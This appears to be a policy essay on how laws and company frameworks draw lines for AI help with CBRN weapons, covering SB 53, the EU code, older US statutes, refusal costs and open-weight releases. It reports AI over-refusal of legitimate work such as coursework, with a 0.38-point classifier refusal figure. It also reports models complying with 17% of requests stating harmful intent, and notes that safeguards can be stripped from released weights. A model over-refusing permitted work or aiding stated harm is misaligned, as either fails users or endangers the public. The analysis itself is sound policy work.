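California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments before they release powerful new models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they face fines for breaking their own commitments, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill. The act does not prohibit chatbots from producing any particular content.

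The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots run on.

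The last condition sensibly limits the comparison to libraries, websites and other sources that don't depend on AI, much as Google's framework does. Without it, a company could excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, and the baseline would rise with every release.

The phrase "substantially similar form" is less clear. If a chatbot repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, the exclusion plainly applies. If it assembles a new plan from facts on thirty public pages, a company could argue that the information is public, and a prosecutor could argue that its form is new. The prosecutor's reading better fits the concern about uplift, since assembling and ordering facts is one of the things novices need help with. It also fits the word "form", which would add little if only the individual facts mattered.

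SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack like Aum Shinrikyo's on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people, would meet the casualty test if it also seriously injured at least 37 others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. SB 53's weapons clause would not cover the BBC's pipe bomb because it was a conventional explosive.

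The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code treats CBRN as one of four risks that developers must always assess. Its description of the risk covers significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing their potential impact, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The description includes accidents as well as attacks and, unlike SB 53, has no minimum number of casualties and no exception for public information. OpenAI copied it almost word for word into the framework it wrote for regulators.

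A developer that follows the code has to define tiers of risk based on what its models can do, and say which tiers it will not accept. In METR's sample document for companies, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), each risk has its own capability tiers and safeguards. So California and the EU have not drawn detailed lines themselves, but mostly require companies to draw one, publish at least part of it and keep to it. The vague words in the companies' thresholds therefore matter more, because a regulator can hardly prove that a company broke a promise about "meaningful" help.

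### Older American laws

Two older federal laws apply to people who pass on weapons information, and neither has SB 53's exception for public material.

The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing fissile material, and on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Publication alone doesn't take information out of the category. Communicating such data is a crime if the person intends it to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe it will. The government invoked this law in the *Progressive* case.

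Under this definition, a model that worked out a real design detail from public physics might produce restricted data, just as the Nth Country physicists did. It is hard to say who would have broken the law, because the model has no intent in the legal sense, the company may not know what the answer contained, and the user may have no way to recognise it as restricted. The definition also explains why Anthropic needed the NNSA, since a company writing a thorough nuclear test on its own could create secrets that its staff had no clearance to hold.

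The other law, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, dates from 1999 and covers explosives as well as weapons of mass destruction. It prohibits teaching someone to make or use them, or distributing information about how to, if the person doing so intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

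This law depends on what the teacher intends or knows, so a terrorist's tutor can commit a crime by giving the same lesson that a chemistry lecturer gives legally. A chatbot company usually knows nothing about the person asking. But some users state a harmful purpose, and in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, models complied with 17% of the requests that stated one. A human expert who knowingly answered those requests might have committed a crime. The drafters in 1999 had no reason to consider whether a company "knows" what a user typed into its software.

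### What strict lines cost

Every refusal rule also blocks some people who mean no harm. A historian may ask why the Manhattan Project tried several ways of making fissile material, a student may need help with a problem set on reactor physics, and a chemist may work on pesticides, some of which are chemically similar to nerve agents. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework.

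Published averages can understate how much filters affect people with ordinary questions about chemistry or biology. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to block weapons questions, increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with chemistry, so the extra refusals probably fall on a small group. If one conversation in 50 were about chemistry or biology, and all the extra refusals occurred there, the filters would refuse an extra 19% of those conversations (0.38% ÷ 0.02). This is a worst case, and the one-in-50 share is invented for illustration. Separate figures for chemists, historians and students would be much more useful than an average over everyone.

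Companies have two main ways to avoid refusing honest users. One is to judge intent. xAI noted in the Grok 4 model card that a model often can't tell malice from curiosity, and it told Grok to refuse only when the intent to do harm was clear, with extra emphasis on CBRN requests. Most honest users still get answers under this approach, but anyone can leave out their purpose or lie about it.

The other way is to check who the user is. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its classifiers. A pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory can presumably pass such a check, and passing is much stronger evidence of who they are than a sentence in a prompt. A schoolteacher or an amateur historian like John Coster-Mullen probably can't, and would face the same restrictions as a stranger with bad intentions. Vetting also gives people a reason to steal the exempt accounts.

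How strict a line should be depends on how much uplift it prevents, and a single rule for all "CBRN" questions would ignore that difference. Refusing to discuss the history of the atomic bomb hinders students and prevents almost no uplift, since someone who learned all of it would still have no fissile material. Refusing detailed help with producing or spreading a nerve agent affects far fewer honest people and blocks help that could plausibly matter.

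### After the weights are public

All of these lines depend on the company controlling the model, which it no longer does once it releases the weights. Classifiers, account bans and usage monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a copy on someone else's computer. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but these are stored in the weights, which the new owner can change. Google warns that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguard, whether it was trained into the model or added around it.

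The developer of an open-weight model also can't correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. When a company learns of a jailbreak in a hosted chatbot, it can update the model overnight, and it can withdraw a model that turns out to be more capable than it thought. Some users of an open-weight model will install a safer version, but a person looking for weapons advice has good reason to keep the old one.

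A refusal rate measured before release is therefore a poor guide to what an open-weight model will do for a determined user. A more relevant test measures what the model can do with its safeguards off, as xAI does when it assesses Grok's dual-use capabilities. If that version would cross the company's threshold, promising safeguards can't bring it back under. The company could leave dangerous material out of the training data, but this works only to the extent that the model can't work out the same answers itself or learn them from documents a user supplies later. Otherwise, the company has to decide whether to release the weights at all.

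Google's framework lets the company release them anyway if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Open models have large benefits. Researchers can inspect them, and hospitals and small firms can run them without sending private data to anyone. But a company can't reverse a bad decision to release open weights, as it could with a hosted model, so the same uncertainty about uplift should weigh more heavily against release.
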